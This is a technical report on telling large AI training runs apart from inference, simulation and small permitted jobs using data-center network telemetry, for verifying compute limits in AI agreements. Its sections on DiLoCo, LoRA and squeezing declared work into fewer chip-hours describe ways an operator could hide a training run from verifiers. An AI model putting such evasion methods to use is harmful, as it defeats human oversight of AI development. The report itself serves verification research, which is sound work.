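# Classifying training, inference and scientific computing workloads from data-center network telemetry

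## The question, the categories and the networks involved

Workload classification means working out what kind of program a group of computers is running without reading the program itself. Companies that rent out computing power already do this to tune their services. Researchers on AI governance have proposed also using it to check compliance with restrictions on AI training. Some of them want governments to restrict the training of very large AI models while leaving other computing alone. Such a restriction is hard to check from outside because the same specialised chips (AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100) can train a giant model, run a finished one for its users, simulate the climate or train a small model that no rule forbids. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement on AI can depend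 on whether states can verify it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security, calling the party that checks compliance the verifier and the party that must demonstrate it the prover. Here the prover runs a data center, and the verifier wants to know whether a large training run is under way among the permitted work. The evidence is network telemetry, which records how much data each machine sent to which other machine and when, but not the content.

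Power consumption is an obvious alternative to network telemetry because data centers already meter it, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, and that no published study gives false-positive rates for detecting training this way. Network traffic should distinguish these workloads better, since a training run spread over thousands of chips normally requires them to exchange data repeatedly. It is uncertain how much better, because direct tests on network data are few and small.

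### Four categories of work

A large training run adjusts a model's weights (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its behaviour) using more arithmetic operations than the agreement allows. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets this limit, called a compute threshold, at a total of 10^24 operations. It would also prohibit heavy further training of existing models, so the category includes that as well as training from scratch.

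Inference serving means running a finished model to answer requests, as a chatbot company does. Scientific simulation computes how a physical system behaves, such as the atmosphere or a protein in water, usually by stepping equations forward in time. The small permitted job is a catch-all for AI work below the threshold, such as a research group's experimental model or modest fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on new examples. Scher and colleagues would leave the smallest training runs unregulated and require approval and monitoring for a middle band. Approved runs in that band are also permitted, so flagging one as a violation would be a classification error.

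Inference and simulation differ from training in what the machines compute, so their traffic patterns may differ too. A small training job differs from a large one only in how many accelerators it uses and for how long, and its traffic may have exactly the same pattern. Even a verifier that recognises training reliably will therefore have to estimate a job's size before it can call the job a violation. Some jobs also combine inference and training, notably reinforcement learning, where a model generates large amounts of text and then trains on the results.

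### The proposals that depend on telling them apart

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued for using classification in domestic regulation. They proposed that cloud companies check what their largest customers were doing. At the time, US Executive Order 14110 required reports on training above a set amount of compute. A later order revoked it in January 2025, which dated the paper's legal setting more than its technical argument. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to stand out by the number of accelerators (tens of thousands), fairly constant use of them, characteristic communication within and between machines, and little traffic with the outside world. The six cloud companies they interviewed reported that providers often collect this kind of data already. The paper does not test the expected features on a large training run.

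Baker and colleagues consider the problem for agreements between states. They cover only "large-scale" activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They divide verification into four claims: the prover's declarations about training, inference and non-AI work are accurate; the declared work obeys the rules; known data centers do nothing undeclared on a large scale; and there are no hidden data centers. Network telemetry from a declared site can help check the declarations and detect undeclared use at that site, but it cannot help find hidden data centers.

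The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends most on this distinction. It would put nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities and let them keep serving existing models. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring "starts with discerning" whether chips are doing inference or training. The treaty's technical body could use network measurements for this, alongside inspectors, cameras, power readings, mechanisms on the chips and reruns of declared work. It could also limit the bandwidth between chips so that they can serve models but not train them, or restrict numerical precision to separate AI from other computing. The operator must power the hardware off if the body cannot get sufficient assurance. A poor classifier could therefore leave permitted users without hardware even if nobody cheated.

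None of these authors would rely on traffic measurements alone to verify a treaty. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring a data center from its perimeter, including its network bandwidth, gives some clues, but that reasonable assurance would take a combination of methods. In an earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. Telemetry is perhaps best used to decide where to investigate further.

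### The networks inside an AI data center

An AI data center has several networks, and what a verifier can learn depends on which of them it measures.

The fastest links are inside the node, a single server that usually holds several accelerators, often eight. Nvidia calls its version of these links NVLink. Baker and colleagues put these links on the scale of terabytes per second, compared with about 100 gigabytes per second for connections between servers. Traffic on the internal links does not normally pass through the data center's ordinary network switches, so it does not appear in measurements from those switches. A job that fits inside one node may send almost no traffic between machines. Some newer systems extend the fast links across a rack of 72 accelerators, so the switch measurements miss even more traffic.

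The fabric, a network of switches in layers, connects the nodes. The lowest switches connect directly to the nodes and the upper ones connect the lower ones, so any node can reach any other. Engineers call traffic between machines inside the data center east-west traffic. It is often convenient to monitor a group of nodes joined by fast links as one unit, called a pod, and to measure only the traffic that crosses its edge.

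Storage machines hold the training data and the saved state of running programs. A training job reads examples from storage and periodically writes a checkpoint there. The checkpoint is a copy of the weights and other working values, which the job can use to restart after a fault. Some operators give storage its own network, and others send storage traffic over the fabric. If storage traffic uses the fabric, checkpoints and exchanges between accelerators can appear in the same records, and an analyst has to separate them by their endpoints and timing.

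The last network connects the data center to the outside world. It carries north-south traffic, including users' requests and the answers sent back. The volume can be small even for a busy text service, since a page of text is a few kilobytes.

A verifier could in principle copy all the traffic on a network. Baker and colleagues calculate that one network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the verifier would have to sample or analyse the data on the spot. Telemetry produces much less data. Its basic unit is the flow record, which gives the source, destination, start time, duration and size of a transfer. Telemetry better protects the prover's secrets, but it doesn't let the verifier see the data or the program directly.

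### What training and inference send over them

Training repeats one step a very large number of times. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of examples and the program scores its output with a number called the loss. In the backward pass the program works back through the model to find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The result is the gradient, which contains one number for every trained weight. The program then uses the gradient to update the weights. In the notation of Baker and colleagues, slightly simplified:

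gᵢ = ∇L(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ denotes the weights at step i, Xᵢ the batch of examples, L the loss, gᵢ the gradient, and u the update rule, which may use earlier gradients as well as the current one.

None of this would use the network on a single accelerator. But a large run usually keeps many replicas, or complete copies of the model, and gives each a different share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. To stay identical, the replicas must sum or average their gradients before they update, and the amount of data they combine grows with the size of the model. In ordinary training this happens at every step. Low-communication methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, let groups of accelerators train independently for many steps before they synchronise, which weakens any test that relies on frequent exchange.

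Inference needs only the forward pass. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights stay fixed throughout, so replicas serving different users have no gradients to share. However, heavy east-west traffic alone does not indicate training. Many models are too large for one accelerator, and the accelerators that jointly hold a replica must exchange intermediate results during both training and inference.

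Engineers have four main ways of dividing the work among accelerators, and large runs generally combine them. In data parallelism, each replica of the model processes different examples, and the replicas combine their gradients. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, which pass results forward and, in training, pass gradients back. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators share the arithmetic of a single layer. They must combine partial results within each layer, so engineers usually keep this traffic on the fastest links. Expert parallelism applies to models built partly from many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Different accelerators hold different experts, and tokens travel to their assigned experts and back. The forward traffic of pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism occurs in both training and inference, while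 their backward traffic and the gradient exchange of data parallelism are specific to training.

Most of these exchanges take the form of collective operations, in which a whole group of accelerators takes part at once:

- All-reduce adds up an array of numbers from every member and gives every member the total. It is the classic way to combine gradients.
- Reduce-scatter also adds the arrays up but leaves each member with only one portion of the total.
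- All-gather collects a portion from each member and gives everyone the whole. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce.
- All-to-all has each member send a different piece of data to every other member, which suits expert parallelism.
- Broadcast copies data from one member to all the rest, for instance when a job loads its weights.

Pipeline parallelism mostly uses plain transfers from one accelerator to the next. Baker and colleagues suggest that when a prover declares training, a verifier could check, for example, whether model weights are involved in all-reduce operations. All-reduce alone does not identify training, because tensor-parallel inference also uses it, as do many scientific codes when they need a total over the whole simulated system. Telling these workloads apart also requires the operation's size, its timing and the set of machines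 taking part.

### Error rates

The only classification errors that matter to a verifier are those that confuse large training runs with permitted workloads, though the classifier may have four labels. Mistaking a molecular simulation for inference does no harm, since both are permitted. Mistaking either for a large training run raises a false alarm, and mistaking a large training run for either misses a violation.

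Three rates describe the classifier's performance. The detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted cases that it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real violations, which matters most to an official responding to an alarm. The counts below are hypothetical and cover a year in which a verifier examines 1,010 jobs.

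| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Permitted jobs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 59 | 951 | 1,010 |

The detection rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Even with these rates, the positive predictive value is 9 out of 59, about 15%, so roughly five in six alarms are for permitted work. The classifier's accuracy, the share of all jobs it classifies correctly, is 95%, compared with 99% for a classifier that never raised an alarm.

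The figure most often quoted in this field is 95% accuracy, which Heim and colleagues cite for classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures. There is reason for caution, because the measurements came from inside the nodes, not from the network, and telling one kind of AI model from another is a different problem from finding a large training run among permitted work. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be prohibitively high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

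### Naming a workload and checking a declaration

A verifier can use telemetry to classify traffic of unknown origin, or to check whether traffic fits a declaration such as "these 2,000 accelerators are running a climate model". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists workload classification and workload verification as separate unsolved problems. This separation seems right, because the two tasks need different reference data and fail in different ways.

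To identify an unknown workload, the verifier needs examples of every workload that might plausibly be running, recorded on hardware like the prover's. It may mislabel an unfamiliar scientific code if the examples include nothing similar. Ansari rates workload classification as deployable today where the operator cooperates, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Heim and colleagues think customers could alter their programs to avoid some forms of monitoring, probably with some loss of performance.

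Checking a declaration is a narrower task, because the verifier needs to know only what the declared program's traffic should look like. It can learn this by running all or part of the program on similar hardware that it trusts. One variant, the one-class check, is trained only on declared, permitted work and flags whatever departs from it. Baker and colleagues describe a related method in which the verifier counts the hours that chips were active and accepts only those whose physical signature, such as the pattern of power draw or input and output bandwidth over time, matches a workload it has confirmed by other means. They note that a prover might fit the declared workload into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, then use the remaining hours for something else. They leave open how practical that would be.

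A further difficulty is that the prover writes the declaration. A prover hiding a training run would presumably declare the permitted job that most resembles it, so a good match would prove little. The verifier would still have to ask whether the traffic fits a large training run equally well, which is the open-ended classification task again. Heim and colleagues combine open-ended classification with checking a declaration in the procedure they sketch for cloud companies. The company first gathers labelled measurements for each large hardware configuration it offers and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. It then asks customers with access to such hardware what they intend to run, compares the answer with the classifier's result, and investigates further where the classifier's confidence is low.

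## Recognising a large training run by its traffic

To classify traffic or check a declaration, a verifier has to know what traffic a large training run should produce, and much of this can be calculated in advance. In *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that for GPT-style language models, the way engineers split the model across accelerators determines which of them exchange data, and the model's dimensions determine how much. They trained eight models with between 1.5 billion and 145 billion parameters (trainable weights), and their formulas predicted computing and communication times with about 95% accuracy. But they knew each model's configuration, whereas a verifier has to infer it from the traffic, and several configurations may fit.

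### Data parallelism

Replicas usually combine their gradients with a ring all-reduce. Suppose N replicas each hold a gradient of G bytes, which is the number of parameters times the bytes per number. Each replica cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. In every round it sends one piece to the next replica in the ring, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After N − 1 rounds each replica holds one finished piece of the total. Another N − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around until every replica has them all. Each replica has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces of G/N bytes:

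bytes sent per replica = 2(N − 1)/N × G

Each replica sends G when there are two replicas and 1.875G when there are sixteen, and always less than 2G. The traffic per replica therefore reveals little about the number of replicas, but the total, 2(N − 1)G, grows with it.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with 128 million parameters on eight accelerators. Each accelerator holds a 256-megabyte gradient, so by the ring formula it sends 448 megabytes per update. Each accelerator processes two batches and adds up the gradients before each exchange. Larger batches make the exchange less frequent but don't change its size.

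Fully sharded training saves memory by giving each accelerator only 1/N of the weights, gradients and other working values. Before an accelerator can compute a layer, it must collect that layer's missing weights with an all-gather, which costs (N − 1)/N × G over the whole model if weights and gradients use the same precision. If it discards the weights after the forward pass, it has to collect them again for the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then adds up the gradients at the same cost, and the total becomes:

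bytes sent per participant = 3(N − 1)/N × G

Fully sharded training sends 50% more data than an ordinary all-reduce. If each accelerator keeps the weights between the forward and backward passes, the volume falls to 2(N − 1)/N × G, the same as for the all-reduce. If it processes the batch in several parts and discards the weights each time, it has to repeat the all-gathers for every part. Fully sharded training also spreads its traffic through the whole step, whereas an ordinary all-reduce sends it near the end.

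### Pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism

Pipeline traffic consists of activations, the intermediate results that one group of layers passes to the next. For a batch of B sequences, each T tokens long, in a model that represents each token by d numbers of s bytes, the activations take up B × T × d × s bytes. They cross each boundary between pipeline stages once in the forward pass, and gradients of the same size return in the backward pass. For their small model, Avesani and colleagues calculate about 50 megabytes each way. Engineers normally split the batch into micro-batches to keep all the stages busy, which divides the same total into more, smaller transfers.

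Tensor parallelism exchanges data of the same shape as pipeline parallelism, but far more often. It typically needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Li and colleagues count six, because their systems recompute some forward results during the backward pass to save memory. For one 2,048-token sequence in their largest model, which has 80 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers, the activations are about 50 megabytes. If eight accelerators share each layer and the model has eight pipeline stages, each accelerator handles ten layers and sends about 5.3 gigabytes of tensor-parallel traffic per sequence, compared with roughly 0.1 gigabytes of pipeline traffic.

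Tensor-parallel traffic normally stays inside the node, and Li and colleagues found that it made up more than 99% of the traffic volume in their experiments. *UB-Mesh* (2025) reports that tensor parallelism and a close variant account for about 97% of the traffic in an in-house model with two trillion parameters. A verifier who only has data from the network switches has to work with the remaining few per cent.

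Expert parallelism produces less regular traffic. Each expert layer needs two all-to-alls in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The model routes tokens to experts as it runs, so the traffic between each pair of accelerators varies from batch to batch. It still has some structure. When Li and colleagues measured a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the return exchange mirrored the outward one, and the backward pass repeated the forward pattern. Traffic also became more even across pairs over the first 500 training steps, as the model learned to spread tokens among its experts.

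### An example with 671 billion parameters

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up about 1.34 terabytes. Suppose a run trains a model of this size on 2,048 accelerators, arranged as 16 replicas of 128, with the weights divided evenly within each replica. Each replica has 16 pipeline stages, one per node, and the eight accelerators in a node share that stage's layers. Each training step takes ten seconds. This setup is illustrative and does not describe how DeepSeek trained its model.

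Each replica sends 2 × 15/16 × 1.34 terabytes, or about 2.5 terabytes per step. Divided among 128 accelerators, this is 19.7 gigabytes each, an average of 15.7 gigabits per second. An accelerator combines its share of the gradient with its 15 counterparts in other replicas, which sit in other nodes, so all this traffic crosses the fabric. The result depends heavily on the sharding:

| Arrangement of the 2,048 accelerators | Sent per accelerator per step | Average rate |
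|---|---|---|
| 16 replicas of 128, ordinary all-reduce | 19.7 GB | 15.7 Gb/s |
| 16 replicas of 128, each share also fully sharded across its 16 counterparts | 29.5 GB | 23.6 Gb/s |
| Fully sharded over all 2,048, with no other split | 4.0 TB | 3,200 Gb/s |

The last arrangement would be hard to run because even a well-ordered ring, which could keep seven-eighths of its traffic inside the nodes, would fill a 400-gigabit link to every accelerator for the whole ten seconds. For the ordinary all-reduce, 32-bit gradients would double the figure and 8-bit gradients would halve it.

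DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its expert traffic could be even larger than its gradient traffic. In the 16-replica layout, each node could hold all the experts for its own layers, which would keep the all-to-all exchanges off the fabric. An operator might instead spread each layer's experts over many nodes. Suppose each accelerator processes 10,000 tokens per step, each token is represented by 7,000 two-byte numbers, and each of 60 expert layers sends every token to eight experts on other nodes. With four exchanges per layer, this comes to about 270 gigabytes per accelerator per step, nearly 14 times the gradient traffic. A verifier who expected gradient traffic to dominate would misread such a run.

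### Sustained volume

A large run keeps sending data at this rate for weeks. In the 16-replica example, the gradient exchange alone moves about 40 terabytes per step, or roughly 350 petabytes a day. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites the training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 H100 accelerators for 54 days.

Published production figures confirm that communication is a large part of training, though few are in bytes. Li and colleagues obtained traces for five unnamed models trained on 384 to 1,664 accelerators at a partner company. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 43%, 53% and 55% of step time, depending on the model. Congestion can lengthen these times without adding traffic, so they cannot be converted directly into traffic volume.

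Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi (2026), in *MonkeyTree*, do give volumes, for one step of two models on 128 accelerators:

| Traffic per step | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3 175B | Crosses the fabric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 35.8 TB | 68.8 TB | No |
| Data parallelism | 840 GB | 2.1 TB | Yes |
| Pipeline parallelism | 48 GB | 72 GB | Yes |

On these numbers, data-parallel traffic is 17.5 times pipeline traffic for Llama and about 29 times for GPT-3. (The paper's text gives 7.5 for Llama, which doesn't match its table.) The numbers are probably calculated, since with four replicas the formula 2(N − 1)G gives exactly 840 gigabytes for 70 billion two-byte gradients and 2.1 terabytes for 175 billion. Zabreyko and colleagues tested their system, which moves jobs between machines to relieve congestion, in simulation and on five machines, not in a production cluster.

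Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens in a step, while gradient traffic depends only on the model and the number of replicas. A verifier should therefore not treat the ratio between them as a fixed property of training.

Sustained traffic volume is fairly stable. Overlapping communication with computation changes when bytes are sent but not how many. Checkpoints add little traffic. If a checkpoint stores 12 bytes per parameter (a 32-bit copy of the weights and two more values per parameter for the update rule), the 671-billion-parameter model writes about eight terabytes, or 3.9 gigabytes per accelerator. This is a fifth of what each accelerator sends in a single step. One broken node normally halts every replica until the job restarts, but ten 10-minute stoppages would reduce a day's traffic by only about 7%.

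### A regular step period

Training traffic comes in bursts because accelerators alternate between computing and exchanging results. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that flows on Meta's training networks switch on and off within milliseconds and that each can reach the full speed of the network card. *Alibaba HPN*, @Scale's conference summary of Alibaba's training network, reports that language-model training produces a few periodic bursts of around 400 gigabits per second on each host, whereas ordinary cloud computing generates millions of small flows, often below 10 gigabits per second.

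These bursts occur within a longer cycle, the training step. In the 16-replica example, an accelerator with a 400-gigabit link takes about 0.4 seconds to send its 19.7 gigabytes, and it does so every ten seconds. A verifier can find the step length by comparing the record of bytes sent with a copy of itself shifted by a trial interval. The two match best when the interval is the step length or a multiple of it. This requires fine-grained telemetry, because 30-second averages would hide a ten-second step completely.

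Overlapping communication with computation makes the cycle less sharp. An accelerator can start sending the gradients of the last layers while it is still computing those of earlier ones. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so in the example it could occupy about 6.7 of the ten seconds. If the exchange were spread evenly over that time, the peak rate would fall from 400 to about 24 gigabits per second, one and a half times the average, but the period would still be ten seconds. Jiang and colleagues, who run a diagnostic system on a production training platform, found that each step still ends with a stretch of data-parallel traffic even with such optimisations. They reconstructed the timing of training steps from flow records with an error below 0.3%.

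Congestion is probably a more common problem for the verifier. It slows the exchange, which lengthens the step, and Zabreyko and colleagues cite an Alibaba report in which it slowed up to 36.1% of jobs. Checkpoints may delay an occasional step. A restart breaks the sequence, but the step length is usually the same once training resumes. It makes sense to look for the period in many short stretches of traffic, since a single calculation over several days could blur it.

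### A fixed and sparse flow matrix

Each accelerator in a large run exchanges data with very few others. In the 16-replica example, it sends gradients to the next accelerator in its ring, and activations or their gradients to one or two pipeline neighbours. It therefore sends data to at most three of the other 2,047 accelerators, or about 0.15%. *Rail-only* (2023) reports a calculation for larger models in which more than 99% of accelerator pairs carry no traffic.

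The flow matrix stays sparse as a training job grows. At Meta, Gangidi and colleagues found that the largest collective operation involves only hundreds of accelerators even when the job uses tens of thousands, because engineers combine several kinds of parallelism. Jiang and colleagues observed that the same pairs communicate throughout a job, which lets them infer its parallelism from flow records. Zabreyko and colleagues note that a ring has only one flow entering and one leaving each rack it spans, however many of its members are in that rack.

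Expert parallelism makes the flow matrix denser. In production jobs using 128 accelerators, Gangidi and colleagues found an average of 15 network connections per accelerator for all-to-all, compared with 4 for each of the other main collectives. Their wider survey of about 30,000 jobs from late 2023 excludes jobs using more than 128 accelerators, and therefore excludes all language-model training. Few published statistics describe the flow matrices of the largest runs.

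Network settings can also mislead a verifier who counts flows. Meta split the traffic between a pair of network cards over several connections to balance the load, using a factor of 16 for language models and 4 for recommendation models. Changing this setting could therefore make the same training program produce many more flow records. Adding up the bytes between each pair of machines avoids the problem.

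The set of pairs can also change during a run, because the operator may replace a failed node and some schedulers move running jobs. In tests by Zabreyko and colleagues, a move added about nine seconds of overhead before training continued elsewhere. The ring then has new members, but the matrix has much the same shape, so a verifier should probably compare shapes rather than require identical addresses. Checkpoints also add links to storage machines, which the verifier can ignore.

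### Use of particular network tiers

Different kinds of parallelism tolerate different delays, so engineers place them on different parts of the network. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress draft that has since expired, gives rough limits: tens of microseconds for tensor parallelism, milliseconds for expert parallelism, tens of milliseconds for pipeline parallelism, and several hundred milliseconds for data parallelism. A large run should therefore show heavy traffic inside nodes, gradient and pipeline traffic on the fabric, and comparatively little traffic to the outside world.

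Meta's design makes the separation unusually clear. Gangidi and colleagues describe a backend network that carries only exchanges between accelerators and a separate frontend network for training data, checkpoints and logs. Checkpoint traffic therefore does not affect the backend record. The backend network groups racks into zones, and the links between zones have less capacity than those within them. Meta's scheduler divides each large job to minimise traffic between zones, so a verifier who measured only the links between zones would underestimate the job.

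The traffic pattern depends on the data center as much as on the workload. Alibaba's network can connect 15,000 accelerators with two layers of switches, so a run that would need a third layer in many data centers may never use one there. Job placement matters too. Zabreyko and colleagues estimate from Alibaba's report that almost half of Alibaba's jobs are spread over more racks than necessary, which sends traffic through higher layers of switches. Restarting a job can change how it is spread. To use the pattern as evidence, the verifier needs the network plan and a current list of machine locations.

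### Low-communication training

The calculations so far do not hold for low-communication training. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each group of accelerators starts from the same weights and trains independently for H steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The groups average these differences and treat the average as if it were a gradient, which a second update rule applies to the shared weights. Every group then starts again from the result. The average traffic between groups per step becomes:

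bytes sent per group per step = 2(N − 1)/N × G/H

The original experiments used H = 500 in their main setting. If each of the 16 replicas in the example became a separate group, an accelerator would still send 19.7 gigabytes at each synchronisation, but only once every 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. Its average rate would fall from 15.7 gigabits to about 31 megabits per second. The burst need not shrink, so a verifier with fine measurements over several hours might still see it. Later variants make detection harder by sending the model a part at a time and using fewer bits per number. At four bits per number, with the traffic spread evenly over the 83 minutes, the rate would be about 8 megabits per second.

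Where the verifier measures determines which traffic patterns remain visible. Inside each group, the pipeline, tensor and expert traffic continues as before, and a group that contains several ordinary replicas still combines their gradients at every step. Traffic within the group therefore keeps its regular period and sparse matrix. Traffic between groups mostly disappears, so one large run may look like 16 unconnected smaller ones. A direct test of whether traffic measurements can detect DiLoCo should accompany the choice of a traffic limit.

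It is less clear how large a run can become this way without losing quality. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on about a trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations, 6% of the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That run is two years old, so it gives only a lower bound on the size the method can reach.

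### Adapter fine-tuning

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces gradient traffic in a different way. It freezes the weights of an existing model and trains a small addition to some of them. For a frozen matrix W with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses:

W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is a small number such as 16. Only A and B change, so the program trains 2rd numbers instead of d². With d = 12,288 and r = 16, this is about 393,000 numbers instead of 151 million, a 384-fold reduction. If the same reduction applied to the whole 671-billion-parameter model, each accelerator's gradient traffic would fall from 19.7 gigabytes to about 51 megabytes per step.

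The other traffic hardly changes. Gradients must still pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, so pipeline and tensor parallelism generate nearly as much traffic as in full training. Fully sharded training still has to gather the frozen weights, and only its reduce-scatter becomes small. But a job with several replicas, each of which fits within its own node, may send almost nothing over the fabric.

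Most LoRA jobs are small and permitted, but a LoRA job can also be large enough to exceed a compute threshold. LoRA avoids calculating gradients for the frozen weights, which saves roughly a third of the arithmetic in full training. The remaining two-thirds still counts towards the threshold, even though gradient traffic falls several hundredfold.

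## Recognising inference serving, and jobs that mix generation with training

Serving a finished model produces no gradient traffic, and the operator can send each request to any replica with spare capacity. When every replica fits inside one node, the switches carry little besides requests and answers. The largest models do not fit in one node, and a replica spread over many nodes can send more data per accelerator than the gradient exchange of a large training run.

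### Inside one replica

A language model answers a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decoding it generates the answer one token at a time. For every token processed, each layer stores numbers called keys and values in the key-value cache, or KV cache. The model uses them when it processes later tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

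Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, recorded the resulting traffic with a software profiler rather than on the network. They served one request at a time, using models with up to 13 billion parameters on nodes with four H100s each. Suppose t accelerators share every layer of a model with L layers, and the prompt has P tokens and the answer D tokens. If d numbers of s bytes represent each token, the all-reduce traffic is:

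bytes sent per accelerator = (2L + 1) × (P + D − 1) × d × s × 2(t − 1)/t

The model needs one all-reduce when it converts tokens into numbers, in addition to the usual two per layer. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 two-byte numbers. When four accelerators share the work, a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer generate about 204 megabytes of traffic per accelerator, although the answer itself is only a few hundred bytes of text.

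The two phases produce very different messages. Xu and colleagues counted 65 all-reduces of about a megabyte each during prefill and 8,255 of about eight kilobytes each during decoding. Decoding therefore needs 127 times as many operations to move roughly the same number of bytes. (The paper's text says that decoding dominates the volume, but its own counts give about 68 megabytes for each phase.)

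Network delay has a large effect when messages are small and frequent. When Xu and colleagues spread a 3-billion-parameter model over eight accelerators in two nodes instead of four in one, the time per output token rose from 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. Operators may still sometimes use tensor parallelism across nodes, because splitting every layer across both nodes was the fastest two-node layout tested for a 13-billion-parameter model.

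### Expert exchanges between nodes

Mixture-of-experts models can put much more traffic on the fabric. DeepSeek published figures covering 24 hours in February 2025 for its service running DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The service handled prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines, an arrangement called disaggregated serving. Each prefill unit used four nodes, and each decoding unit used 18 nodes with 144 accelerators in total. Each layer had 256 experts, and eight of them processed each token. An accelerator in a decoding unit held only two of the 256, so most of the experts that processed a token were on other nodes.

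DeepSeek did not report the traffic, but other published numbers allow an estimate. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, about 7,000 numbers represent each token, and they travel to the experts at one byte each and return at two bytes each. With eight experts and about 60 expert layers, this comes to:

8 × 7,000 × (1 + 2) × 60 ≈ 10 megabytes per token

DeepSeek's decoding nodes each averaged 14,800 output tokens per second, or 1,850 per accelerator. Each accelerator would therefore send about 150 gigabits per second, nearly ten times the gradient traffic in the 16-replica training example. Zhao and colleagues write that in online serving these exchanges go entirely through the network cards, so switch measurements should include them. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a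 12-node reproduction reached 22,300 output tokens per second per node. By the same arithmetic, each accelerator would send about 225 gigabits per second.

A verifier who treated heavy internal traffic as a sign of training would therefore flag DeepSeek's chatbot as training. All-to-all exchanges do not identify serving either, because DeepSeek also spread the experts over eight nodes when it trained the model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

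How evenly the exchange is spread across experts might help a little to distinguish serving from training. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, note that training balances the load across experts, whereas users' requests can send many more tokens to some experts than to others. This would make the flow matrix uneven during serving. But operators try to correct the imbalance because it leaves accelerators idle. DeepSeek, for example, kept 32 extra copies of experts in each unit.

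### Moving the key-value cache

In disaggregated serving, the prefill machines must send each request's KV cache to the machines that generate the answer. *ARK* (2026) calls this arrangement common practice and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot as a production example. The trade newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use it.

The transfer grows with the length of the prompt and depends heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues report cache sizes of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama-3.1 405B. A 32,000-token prompt therefore produces about 2.2 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3 and 16.5 gigabytes in the Llama model. DeepSeek's prefill nodes averaged 73,700 input tokens per second. At that rate, if the whole cache moves for every request, each accelerator sends about 5 gigabits per second, far less than it sends in the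 expert exchanges.

Researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University compared newer models in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) by dividing the size of the cache by the measured prefill time, which gives the rate at which eight accelerators produce it. For prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the rate was 60 gigabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5 and 4.7 for MiMo-V2-Flash, most of whose layers keep only a short stretch of recent text. A prefill cluster of 512 accelerators running MiniMax-M2.5 would have to send about 3.8 terabits per second.

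These transfers go one way, and each starts when a particular request is ready. *SARA* (2026) models them as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate, here the rate of user requests. If an average of n transfers start in each window, the number typically varies by about √n. A service with 100 requests per second would vary by about 10% from one second to the next, and one with 10,000 by about 1%. The total traffic of a very large service could therefore look almost flat, and the verifier would have to examine individual flows to see the irregular timing. Real demand is probably less smooth than in this model. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites BurstGPT, a public record of more than ten million requests over 213 days, which documents bursts in the use of a Microsoft-hosted GPT service.

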